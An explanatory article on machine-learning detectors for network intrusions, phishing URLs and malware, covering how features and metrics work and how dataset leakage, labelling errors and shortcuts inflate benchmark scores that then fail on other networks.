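# Machine-learning detectors of network intrusions, phishing URLs and malware: why near-perfect benchmark accuracy often fails to transfer

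## What do these classifiers do, and what does a 99% score measure?

Machine-learning attack detectors sort network traffic, web addresses or files into harmful and harmless, using patterns learned from examples that people or other software have already sorted. Research concentrates on three kinds. Network intrusion detectors examine traffic for signs that someone is breaking into a computer or knocking it offline. Phishing detectors examine links and web pages for signs of an attempt to trick people into giving up passwords or card numbers. Malware detectors examine program files for harmful code.

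Papers on detecting network intrusions, phishing URLs and malware regularly report accuracy of 99% or more on a public dataset of labelled examples. The same models often do far worse on data from other sources. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, got nearly perfect results when they trained and tested intrusion detectors on the same dataset. When they tested on a different dataset, most results were about as good as guessing.

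### What the detectors look at

An intrusion detector usually works from flows. A flow is a record in which software summarizes one conversation between two computers, giving counts, sizes and timings but not the content. For example, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes a password-guessing attack that researchers ran against a server in their own test network on the afternoon of 14 February 2018. For an hour and a half, a tool called Patator tried to log in over SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins, drawing guesses from a dictionary of 90 million words. A program named CICFlowMeter then computed more than 80 features for every flow.

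A single password guess might leave a record with these illustrative values: port 22 (SSH), 2.3 seconds, 21 packets out and 24 back, and an average outgoing packet of 95 bytes. The record doesn't include the password or show that the login failed. A classifier that sees such records one at a time can only learn that flows of roughly this length and size to port 22 are usually guesses. Some datasets have more detail, such as the older KDD99, whose records include the number of failed logins and the number of connections to the same machine in the past two seconds.

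A phishing detector can work from the address alone. The made-up link `secure-login.mybank.account-check.example/verify` has 48 characters, three dots, two hyphens, no digits, two subdomains (the parts in front of `account-check.example`) and the top-level domain `example`. The classifier receives these values instead of the link. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (Emmanuel and Oghie, 2026) uses 16 such features and reduces the top-level domain to its length and a yes-or-no flag for suspicious endings. Other detectors also use information from outside the address. *PHISHREV+* (2026) uses a dataset with 87 features per URL, including the number of links on the page and the age of the domain.

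Program files have no obvious list of measurements, so researchers have to construct one. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) turns each Windows program into a vector of 2,568 numbers without running it. Some come from the file's headers, which tell Windows how to load it. Others describe how often each byte value occurs, what the digital signature looks like, or whether the file contains any of 76 telltale strings and patterns. Another 88 record errors and warnings from parsing the file, because malware packed or altered after compilation often doesn't parse properly.

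### Learning from labelled examples

After this step, all three detectors take a list of numbers and return a score. A supervised classifier learns its scoring rule from thousands or millions of labelled records. A training algorithm compares the model's outputs with the labels and adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch. A trained decision tree is a sequence of tests (for example, port 22, then fewer than 30 packets, then an average size below 100 bytes). A trained neural network is a large set of weights, which are harder to interpret. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which the operator can adjust.

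Signature-based tools such as Snort and Suricata need no training because experts write their rules by hand. A rule might raise an alarm after ten failed logins from one address within a minute. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) describes these tools as accurate on known attacks, but weak against new ones and in need of frequent updates.

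Anomaly detectors learn from harmless traffic only and flag whatever departs from it. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes normal traffic to each server as a set of ranges, such as an average packet length between 120 and 860 bytes. It was tested on a dataset covering one working week, with no attacks on Monday and only password guessing on Tuesday. After training on Monday alone, IDSForge reached an F1 score (defined below) of 97.55% on a test set with attacks from the whole week. Two supervised detectors trained on labelled data up to Tuesday reached 78.57% and 63.29%, presumably because they had seen only Tuesday's kind of attack. They caught up once they were trained on the full week. The drawback of anomaly detectors, as Campos notes, is that they raise false alarms on rare but harmless behaviour. A test network with 25 simulated users probably has less of that behaviour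 than most offices.

### From four counts to a score

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 flows, of which 200 are attacks. Its results fit in a small table known as a confusion matrix.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attacks | 180 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| 800 benign flows | 8 false positives (FP) | 792 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts.

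| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all items that the detector gets right | (TP + TN) / all items | 97.2% |
| Recall: share of attacks that it flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| Precision: share of alarms that are real attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 95.7% |
| False-positive rate: share of benign items that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 92.8% |
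| Balanced accuracy: mean of recall and (1 − false-positive rate) | (TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)) / 2 | 94.5% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.91 |

MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, including the true negatives that F1 leaves out. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is near 0 for guessing. When a dataset has many attack types, researchers often compute F1 for each type and report the plain average, called macro-F1, so that a type with fifty examples counts as much as one with fifty thousand.

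Most headline results report accuracy, which is also the easiest metric to score well on without detecting anything. On a network with 20,000 benign flows and 100 attacks, a program that labels every flow benign is 99.5% accurate. Its recall and F1 are both zero. Its precision is undefined because it raises no alarms, and its MCC is 0/0, which people conventionally report as 0.

Training can unintentionally produce something close to this program. Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, used UNSW-NB15, a network dataset in which denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic or requests that knock a service offline) made up 0.64% of the records. Before any correction, their model found 0.30% of those attacks. A model that never reported one would have been right on 99.36% of records, so learning to detect them would have reduced the training error very little. Recall rose to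 97.6% after they gave the rare class more weight, rebalanced the training data and selected the model by F1.

A detector's scores depend on its threshold as well as its model. If the operator of the detector in the table raises the threshold, the counts might become 150 attacks caught, 50 missed and 2 false alarms. Recall then falls to 75%, precision rises to 98.7% and accuracy drops to 94.8%, even though the model is unchanged. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) sets a conservative threshold because close to half of its training data was phishing, compared with about 1% of real inbound traffic.

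Some measures don't depend on a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it (ROC AUC) is the chance that a randomly picked attack scores higher than a randomly picked benign item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with an AUC near 1 can still make a fair number of mistakes. The malware classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained has an AUC above 0.99, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless files, it misses about one malicious file in 18. They add that many malware tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

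The precision-recall curve instead plots precision against recall. The area under it, which is close to average precision, depends heavily on how common attacks are. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) reports this area and the precision at 90% recall, on the grounds that users of phishing filters mind blocked legitimate sites most.

### Where the examples come from

Most published scores are based on a few public datasets. The table below gives their sizes and origins. The information on KDD99 comes from UCI, and that on UNSW-NB15 from the University of New South Wales (UNSW). For the two CIC datasets, it comes from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* and its page on the 2018 successor, except for the flow counts, which come from Campos. The sources for the other datasets are Fu and colleagues for TON_IoT, Prasad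 and Chandra's *PhiUSIIL Phishing URL (Website)* (2024) for PhiUSIIL, Dalton and colleagues for PhreshPhish, and Joyce and colleagues for EMBER. The record counts for NSL-KDD come from *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026).

| Dataset | Year | Size | Origin of attacks and benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 1999 | about 5 million training and 2 million test records | Attacks staged on a simulated US Air Force network |
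| NSL-KDD | 2009 | 125,973 training and 22,544 test records | KDD99 without its duplicate records |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | 2,540,044 records | Synthetic attacks mixed with real normal activity |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | 2.8 million flows | Attacks run to a timetable over five days; benign traffic generated from the habits of 25 users |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | 16 million flows | The same method on a larger network in Amazon's cloud |
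| TON_IoT | about 2020 | 22.3 million records | Testbed of internet-connected household and industrial devices |
| PhiUSIIL | 2024 | 235,795 URLs, 43% phishing | Mostly recent URLs, with features from the address and the page's source code |
| PhreshPhish | 2025 | 616,993 web pages, 41% phishing | Phishing from three reporting feeds; benign pages from real users' browsing and Google searches |
| Drebin | 2014 | about 129,000 Android apps, 5,560 malicious | Apps from Google Play, other markets and malware collections |
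| AndroZoo | 2016 onwards | millions of Android apps, still growing | Apps from Google Play and other markets, with antivirus results |
| EMBER | 2017, 2018, 2024 | 1.0, 1.1 and 3.2 million files | In the 2024 edition, files newly submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal |

In 2009 Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues found a huge number of redundant records in the KDD99 dataset, which bias a learning algorithm towards whatever is repeated most. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version made to fix this problem. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, advises using even NSL-KDD with reservations, if at all, because of its age. Researchers still report results on it, partly to compare them with earlier work.

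In all the network datasets here, the people who assembled the data also arranged the attacks, which makes labelling simple. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity labelled flows using its own attack schedule and the addresses, ports and protocols involved. But a model is then trained on examples of each attack that come from only one or two tools, on one network, over about an hour. Most flows are also benign (80% in CIC-IDS2017 and 83% in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, by Cantone and colleagues' count).

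Phishing and malware collections contain real attacks, but the attackers leave no record to label them by, so the labels have to come from other detectors or from people who report suspicious pages. EMBER2024, a malware dataset by Joyce and colleagues, labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and benign if none do after at least 30 days. It excludes files in between. A high score on EMBER2024 therefore measures agreement with the antivirus industry's eventual verdict on files where that verdict was clear.

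### Scores above 99%

Four results from 2026 are representative of what researchers now report. *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Luna, Niure Kandel and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 99.68% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Islam and Saha report 99.84% on the same dataset, using only three classes of traffic. Fu and colleagues' IDSForge has F1 scores of 99.65% on CIC-IDS2017, 99.89% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 99.48% on TON_IoT, on test sets they balanced to be half attack and half benign. For phishing, Emmanuel and Oghie report 99.24% accuracy on PhiUSIIL. Campos's survey of earlier work includes a decision tree with a test accuracy of 100% on UNSW-NB15.

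These numbers aren't comparable, since the classes, the mix of attacks and the measures all differ, but they all leave almost no room for improvement. On CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge scores only 0.02 points of F1 higher than the supervised model ET-BERT, and when Fu and colleagues compared six basic families of model, plain tree models already reached 99.4%. So the benchmark can no longer separate a good supervised detector from a slightly better one. It does still separate anomaly detectors, since the seven older ones in the same comparison scored between 55% and 94%.

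It's tempting to treat a 99.24% as a fluke or as noise, but it's neither. Emmanuel and Oghie tested on 47,159 URLs, which puts the standard error of their accuracy at about 0.04 percentage points. Another random fifth of PhiUSIIL would very likely give nearly the same number. The pair used a random split, so the test URLs came from the same collection as the training URLs, with the same collection method and the same proportion of phishing. The score is a precise estimate of how often the model will agree with PhiUSIIL's labels on more of PhiUSIIL, and they say themselves that they don't claim it carries over to other datasets. (There is one wrinkle. Their training and test sets add up to 235,795, the size of the dataset before they removed 2,139 duplicate and invalid URLs, so some duplicates may sit on both sides of the split.)

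### Three ways the data can change

A random split guarantees that test data resemble training data, but data in real use may differ from the training data. Any such difference is called dataset shift. It takes three forms, depending on which probability changes. Here x stands for an item's features and y for its true label, attack or benign.

Covariate shift (changed inputs) means that P(x), the chance of meeting an item with given features, changes while P(y | x), the chance that such an item is an attack, stays the same. The benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017 covers web browsing, file transfer, SSH and email. A company that also runs video calls and nightly backups will produce long, heavy flows unlike anything in training. These flows would be just as harmless in the test network, but the model has to extrapolate to classify them. Similarly, the EMBER2024 test set includes 75 malware families,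 each with at least ten files, that are missing from the training set.

When the base rate changes, the proportion of attacks, P(y), changes, but attacks and benign items each look the same as before. Phishing pages make up 46% of the PhreshPhish test set. Dalton and colleagues consider that far higher than the rate a deployed filter encounters, so they built further test sets with rates from 0.05% to 5%. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same under this kind of shift because each is computed within one class, but precision, F1 and accuracy change. When attacks are rare enough, most alarms can be false even if the detector seems excellent.

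The most damaging form is a change in P(y | x), the relation between features and label. Dalton and colleagues describe an example. Pages that demand a CAPTCHA (a puzzle to check that a visitor is human) have mostly been legitimate, but phishers increasingly put CAPTCHAs in front of their own pages to keep automated scanners out. A model that learned to treat a CAPTCHA as a sign of safety now has the wrong rule, and training on more data from the old period would only reinforce it.

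Real cases usually mix the three forms. According to UCI, the KDD99 test data do not follow the same distribution as the training data and include 14 attack types absent from training, which changes the inputs and can change the proportions too. An operator can spot changed inputs by comparing this month's feature values with last year's, without knowing which items are attacks. Spotting a changed relation takes longer because it requires fresh labels. EMBER2024, for example, waited at least 30 days before accepting that a file was harmless.

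## Why do intrusion detectors score so high on their own benchmark?

Randomly splitting network traffic into training and test sets makes the two much more alike than the size of the datasets suggests. The version of CIC-IDS2017 that Campos prepared for testing has about 557,000 attack flows, but by Campos's count they come from only 14 campaigns, each a single run of one attack. A model can score very high by remembering what those 14 runs looked like, and errors in the data and quirks of the test network make this even easier.

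### Near-copies on both sides of the split

The attack tool Slowloris ties up a web server by opening many connections and sending each request in tiny pieces, so the server keeps waiting for the rest. One run leaves thousands of flows that differ by only a few milliseconds or bytes. Password guessing is similar, since every failed login follows the same steps. When researchers shuffle the records and set 30% aside for testing, about 70% of each attack goes into training and the rest into the test. This is leakage, because a detector in real use wouldn't have labelled flows from the attack it is trying to catch.

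Suppose a dataset contains two password-guessing campaigns. Campaign A produced 3,000 flows, each with about 2.3 seconds of duration and 21 outgoing packets. Campaign B used another tool and produced 1,000 flows of about 0.4 seconds and 9 packets. The benign traffic includes some flows of about 0.5 seconds and 10 packets, and others of about 2.5 seconds and 20 packets. A simple classifier gives each new flow the label of the most similar flow in the training data.

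| Test | Attack flows in the test | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70/30 split | about 1,200 | about 1,200 | 100% |
| Campaign B held out | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Campaign A held out | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |

Under the random split, every attack flow in the test set has near-copies in training, and the classifier gives it the same label. When campaign B is held out, the training flows most similar to it are the short benign ones, so the classifier labels all of B benign. The same happens when A is held out. The classifier has learned what two particular campaigns looked like, which is useful only if someone runs the same tool with the same settings again.

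Real models generalize better than this, but they can score well on a random split without doing so. If a test flow has ten near-copies, the chance that a 70/30 split leaves none of them in the training set is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help much, because it leaves near-copies in place, such as flows lasting 2.29 and 2.31 seconds.

The repetition also makes the usual margin of error misleading. For judging whether the model would catch the next campaign, a test set with 150,000 attack flows has a sample size closer to 14. That is too few to estimate recall to within the fraction of a percentage point that the flow count suggests.

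### Holding out whole campaigns

Campos first tested the way most papers do. On CIC-IDS2017, with default settings and a random 70/30 split, a decision tree and a random forest (a model that averages many trees) both reached an F1 of 0.997 at separating attacks from benign traffic. Elmrabit and colleagues had reported 0.996 and 0.997 in the 2020 study that Campos set out to replicate. Ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten random parts and tests on each in turn, gave 0.999. Standard software can therefore reach near-perfect scores on this dataset without tuning.

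Campos then ran a held-out-campaign test, which trains a model on all campaigns but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each campaign. The public datasets don't mark campaigns, so Campos used the boundaries between days to approximate some of them. The models were random forests and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Campos tested four versions of each, with trees between 3 and 10 levels deep. The table shows the best result on each dataset for distinguishing attacks from benign traffic. CNS-IDS2017 is a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 traffic that Liu, Engelen and colleagues rebuilt from the original packet recordings in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022).

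| Dataset | Test | Best model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random split | Decision tree | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Campaigns held out | XGBoost, depth 3 | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| CNS-IDS2017 | Campaigns held out | XGBoost, depth 3 | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Campaigns held out | Random forest, depth 3 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

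On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best model missed more than half of the attack flows. If anything, its score of 0.596 is generous, because it is the highest of eight results on the held-out data, and the lowest was 0.289. Scores were worse when the model also had to name the type of attack, with a best F1 of 0.506. In the confusion matrix that Campos shows, a model recognized 0.5% of the password-guessing flows.

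However, Campos also limited tree depth and removed some benign flows from the training data, only in the held-out runs. These changes probably matter less than the split, but the drop from 0.997 to 0.596 doesn't measure leakage alone.

On the corrected data, XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.949 with trees three levels deep to 0.863 with trees ten levels deep. Deeper trees can fit the peculiarities of individual campaigns, which raises the score if the test set contains the same campaigns but lowers it otherwise. A researcher who picks a model by its random-split score may therefore pick the one that memorizes most.

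On UNSW-NB15, by contrast, a random forest distinguished attacks from benign traffic with a balanced accuracy of 99.3% even when campaigns were held out, so the high score on this dataset doesn't depend on having flows from the same campaign in training. This is probably because Campos divides every attack type in the dataset into four campaigns, so holding one out leaves three in training, all from the same traffic generator.

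The same type of model had a balanced accuracy of only 38.2% when it had to sort the flows into ten classes (guessing would give 10%). XGBoost fell further, from 96.9% to 25.4%. Leakage does not explain this drop, because both numbers come from held-out tests and only the task differs. Campos attributes it mostly to class imbalance. There are 215,481 flows labelled Generic and 174 labelled Worms, and the forest recognized only Generic and benign flows consistently. For example, it labelled many denial-of-service flows as Exploits. Its recall was still 80.5% when every flow counted equally, which would look respectable if reported alone.

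Campos also tried specialist models, each of which separates one attack type from everything else. On UNSW-NB15, all but one had a recall above 95%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a specialist raised recall for distributed denial-of-service floods (sent from many machines at once) from 0.2% to 68.4%, but only about half of its alarms were correct.

### Errors in how the datasets were built

The scores of 0.596 and 0.949 come from the same recorded traffic, so something must have gone badly wrong between the packets and the published table of flows. In 2021, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined that process by hand and found several faults, which they reported in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*.

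The largest error is in how CICFlowMeter, the program that turned packets into flows, handled the end of a connection. Most internet connections use TCP, a protocol in which each side sets a flag called FIN when it has finished sending, and the connection ends only when both sides have done so. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN, so the few packets that followed became a separate flow with the same label. Engelen and colleagues call these extra flows TCP appendices, and they make up 25.9% of the dataset. For example, joining the appendices to the flows they belong to reduces the number of flows of password guessing against a file server from 7,934 to 3,984.

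A model can classify an appendix without learning what makes the traffic harmful. The appendix's header lengths, packet counts and window sizes depend on the software at either end of the connection, so they differ between attack tools. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest used four such features to tell the appendices of different attacks apart.

The labels were also flawed because they were based on addresses and the attack schedule. Any flow from the attacker's machine during the attack was labelled an attack, even if it was empty, as many were. In the botnet class, two out of three attempts by infected machines to reach their controller were rejected. After Slowloris brought the server down, the attack's later connections failed too. Engelen and colleagues gave such flows a separate label, "attempted". This is a judgement call, since a failed connection from an attacker is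 still evidence of an attack, but a detector that looks at one flow at a time can't recognise it as such.

The DoS Hulk attack in CIC-IDS2017 was faulty. Hulk is meant to make a web server hold connections open for about two minutes, but this version sends requests to close each connection, which Engelen and colleagues say makes the attack ineffective. It is still the largest attack class in the dataset, with about 230,000 flows.

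Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original flows, then trained a random forest on both the original and corrected versions, each with a random 75/25 split. In the corrected version, they counted attempted attacks as benign.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,271,326 | 1,823,964 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
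| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

(Their paper also lists 447,362 attempted flows. That is exactly the drop in the benign count, so it looks like a slip; the changes in the attack classes add up to about 9,100.)

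Correcting the dataset left overall accuracy at 0.99, even though a quarter of the original records were meaningless artifacts and 90% of the flows labeled as web password guessing contained no attack. The corrected score for cross-site scripting means little because it rests on about seven test flows, a quarter of the 27 available.

In 2022 Rosay, Cheval and colleagues reported more errors in *Network Intrusion Detection*, counting 34 wrongly calculated features in the published files. Later versions of CICFlowMeter fixed some of these, but 23 errors remained in the version they examined. That version swapped the counts of SYN flags (which open a connection) and PSH flags (which ask for immediate delivery), and rounded some ratios down to whole numbers. It also misread packets of other protocols, recording some messages that machines use to look up each other's hardware addresses as internet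 traffic from the nonexistent address 8.0.6.4.

Rosay and colleagues also found contradictory labels. Some leftover endings of attack connections were labelled attack, while others that looked just like them were labelled benign. On the Thursday afternoon of the recording, many flows labelled benign looked like a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports on a machine to see which are open. Rosay and colleagues believe the dataset's creators labelled the second stage of a break-in as normal traffic. They couldn't confirm this without the original labelling software, which isn't public, so they left that afternoon out.

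Their corrected dataset has 1.84 million flows instead of 2.83 million. They compared seven kinds of model on random splits of both versions, with equal numbers of attack and benign flows. The weakest model, a linear one, improved from 88.1% to 96.6% accuracy, and its false-positive rate fell from 22.1% to 6.4%. The random forest's accuracy rose only from 99.90% to 99.96%. Tree models could classify flows accurately despite the errors, so anyone who checked the original dataset by training a random forest on it would have concluded that it was fine.

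The problems extend beyond CIC-IDS2017. Rosay and colleagues looked for four signs of them in the five datasets that the institute had made with CICFlowMeter and found them in every one. Liu and colleagues report errors in both CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in how the attacks were run and documented and in the features and labels. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes faults in the recording itself, including duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and attacks that have no correct label. Packet order matters because CICFlowMeter treats the sender of the first packet as the one that started the conversation, so swapping two packets could turn every "outgoing" feature into an "incoming" one.

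### How much of the drop is leakage?

Comparing Campos's results with those on corrected data gives a rough answer. On the original data, going from a random split to held-out campaigns lowers F1 by 0.40. On corrected data the same change seems to cost about 0.05, since Campos's held-out F1 is 0.949 and the random forest of Rosay and colleagues scored 0.9996 on a random split. (The two corrections were separate projects, and the proportion of attacks differs, so the 0.05 is approximate.)

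On clean data, near-copies alone inflate attack-versus-benign scores by only a few points. Most of the drop on the original data seems to come from bad records, and the random split hid their effect. Under a random split, a model can learn that a certain kind of appendix goes with a certain attack, and the same kind of appendix appears in the test set. When the whole campaign is left out of training, the training data doesn't contain that pairing.

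Port scans are probably the clearest case. Campos merged the dataset's main port scan, which ran on another day, into the infiltration class, where it makes up nearly all of the 158,840 flows. If Rosay and colleagues are right about Thursday afternoon, the training data still contained a similar scan labelled harmless whenever Campos held out the main scan. Campos's multiclass model recognized none of the infiltration flows. In the corrected dataset, the class has about 72,000 more flows and one more campaign, as it would if the Thursday scan had been relabelled, and the model recognized most infiltration flows. Campos doesn't attribute the earlier failure to mislabelling, but the results are consistent with that explanation.

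The correction may also have made the test easier. Campos kept only successful attacks from CNS-IDS2017, which removed failed connections that are among the hardest flows to recognize. These were few compared with the 505,000 attack flows that remain. A bigger reason for caution is that nearly half of the remaining flows are port scans, which look much alike. The F1 of 0.949 therefore partly measures how well a detector recognizes port scans after seeing others.

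All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 ran on one day, each with a different program, and Campos treated each program as a campaign. When Slowloris is held out, the model has to recognize it after training on Hulk, GoldenEye and the others. Similarly, it has to recognize password guessing against a file server after training on guessing against SSH. Some of the measured drop therefore comes from testing on an unfamiliar tool, which is a harder task than the random split set, and not from correcting the random split. Campos calls this a conservative test, which seems fair. Unfamiliar tools can't explain the difference between the original and corrected data, because Campos grouped the denial-of-service and password-guessing tools in the same way in both.

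### Splitting by time

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, a June 2026 preprint, keeps the models, features and data the same and changes only the train-test split. It uses about 876,000 flows in 15 classes from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and compares three splits, each with 60% of the flows for training and 40% for testing. One split is random, one trains on the earliest 60% of each class, and one cuts the whole dataset at a single point in time. It reports macro-F1 scores.

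| Model | Random | Earliest 60% of each class | Single cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.021 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.025 |
| Neural network | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.021 |

The preprint attributes the collapse to different attacks running on different days. Splitting the data at a single point in time therefore put seven attack families entirely in the test period, and the models detected none of them. This is close to true by definition, since a classifier can't output a class that was absent from its training data. It's more informative that the models tended to label the new attacks benign. The random forest's false-positive rate was only 0.11%, but it raised hardly any alarms. The two supervised detectors in Fu and colleagues' comparison, which were trained only on the attacks up to Tuesday, had a milder form of the same problem.

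The preprint concludes from the middle column that drift within known attacks is mild, and that unseen attacks cause the collapse. The second claim is well supported, but the first is weaker than it looks, because most attacks in this dataset ran once or twice. If an attack ran for an hour, the model trains on the earliest 60% of its flows and is tested on the rest of the same campaign. The training and test sets therefore still contain near-identical flows, much as they do in a random split, and the test measures drift over minutes.

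A control experiment in the same preprint has a similar limit, because it can't detect near-copies of test flows in the training data. When the models were trained on shuffled labels, macro-F1 fell to 0.065, about what guessing gives with 15 classes. The preprint presents this as confirmation that there is no leakage. The control does rule out some kinds, such as a feature that contains the answer for the test flows. But shuffling gives a test flow and its copy unrelated labels, so memorizing the copy no longer helps, and the score would fall to chance whether or not the original test had near-copies.

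The preprint describes the single cut as a deliberate worst case. Campos's test is less extreme, since the model has usually been trained on the same kind of attack from another run or tool. A deployed detector would encounter both situations. It would also encounter many repeats of old attacks, and for those the random-split score may be about right.

### Shortcuts that no split removes

Even a perfect train-test split can't help if every attack campaign in the dataset shares the same telltale feature. The crudest such feature is the network address. In many test networks, all the attacks come from one machine or hit one victim, so checking the address separates attacks from normal traffic. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) say in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* that researchers still submit papers in which the model gets every feature, including addresses. The published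 CIC-IDS2017 files contain addresses and timestamps, and Engelen and colleagues advise removing both before training.

Removing them isn't always enough. Catillo and colleagues point to earlier work in which OneR, a method that classifies by a single feature, did fairly well on many academic datasets. It did so because attack and benign traffic in these datasets hardly overlap. In *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022) examined 67 attack classes in five popular datasets, including UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. Their measure of overlap with benign traffic was below 0.1 for almost every class, and zero for many. When they inspected the classes by hand, they found that 22 consisted mostly of highly repetitive traffic, and that most flows in 16 carried artefacts of the simulation or of the feature extraction. Only 10 classes had no problems. A small neural network that learns to judge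 whether two flows belong to the same class passed 95% accuracy on nearly all the classes after at most 200 examples.

In *AI/ML for Network Security: The Emperor has no Clothes*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present Trustee, a tool for finding out which features a trained model relies on. It takes the model and its training data and produces a decision tree that makes nearly the same decisions. A person can read the tree from the top to see which tests settle most cases. Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models that they could fully reproduce, and found that some relied on shortcuts (features whose link with the label was accidental) and some failed on inputs unlike their training data.

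*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes an attempt to remove such shortcuts. Researchers trained four models on traffic from a university network and extracted a tree from each. The top parts of the trees were identical and relied on time to live, a counter in each packet that starts at a value set by the operating system and drops by one at every router. In a small test setup, this counter can reveal which machine sent the packet. When the researchers removed this shortcut and retrained, all the new models relied on the initial window size, the amount of data a computer will accept at the start of a connection, which also depends mostly on the operating system. After removing that too, the researchers saw no obvious shortcuts, but they said that closer reading of the trees might reveal more.

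Different kinds of model learned the same shortcut, so agreement between models is not reassuring. Removing one shortcut exposed the next, which nobody would have noticed from the scores alone.

Errors in the data can also create shortcuts. Engelen and colleagues found that, in the original CIC-IDS2017, the random forest recognized botnet traffic by its RST packets, which a computer sends to refuse or break off a connection. The model had learned to spot failed connections. After the correction, the absence of RST packets became an important sign of botnet traffic instead. For the slow HTTP attack, removing the failed connections led the model to use the time between packets, which a human analyst would also look at because the attack works by sending data slowly.

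Campos found that some models tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had fairly high recall for cross-site scripting, an attack that hides a script in the text someone submits to a web page. This is suspicious because recognizing the attack requires reading that text, which flow records don't include. Campos suspects that the models learned side effects of the simulation, such as typical flow lengths or packet timings, and would miss the same attack from another tool. The held-out-campaign test doesn't rule this out, because both scripting campaigns in the dataset came from the same project, so a model could learn a quirk of the test setup from one and find it again in the other. Testing on traffic recorded elsewhere is a better check. When Campos trained on one CIC dataset and tested on the other, performance mostly dropped sharply.

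Anomaly detectors can also benefit from an unrealistic recording. One well-known example, Kitsune, computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input and do so poorly when it is unusual. A final autoencoder combines their errors into an anomaly score. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, tested Kitsune on a recording from its developers. The recording is just under two hours long and comes from a small wireless network of nine smart devices and three PCs. Partway through, the malware Mirai starts up and spreads.

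For comparison, they used a boxplot, a standard way to find outliers from the 1970s. It looks only at the number of packets in a sliding 10-second window. It takes the lower and upper quartiles of that count from a stretch of clean traffic, then flags any window whose count is below the lower quartile or above the upper one by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. If the quartiles were 200 and 300 packets, for example, it would flag windows with fewer than 50 or more than 450.

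| Detector | ROC AUC | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Recall with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Boxplot on packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The boxplot won because the attack is easy to detect in this recording. The packet count jumps when the attack starts, after 74 minutes. All benign traffic also seems to stop at that moment, even though the network has twelve devices, and Arp and colleagues suspect that someone merged separate recordings. They note that the result doesn't show that Kitsune is useless against other attacks, or that the boxplot is useful against Mirai in the wild. On a real network, an infected device would probably add only a small fraction to the total traffic, so a rule that counts packets would have little to detect.

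## What happens when an intrusion detector meets another network?

Detection usually gets much worse. Researchers usually measure this with a cross-dataset test, training a model on one dataset and testing it, without retraining, on another from a different network. The size of the drop depends on the attack, on which dataset is used for training, and on how the researchers prepared both datasets. The test removes leakage, because no campaign has flows in both datasets, and a shortcut that exists only in the training network stops helping. But several other things change along with the network, so the drop is harder to interpret than it looks.

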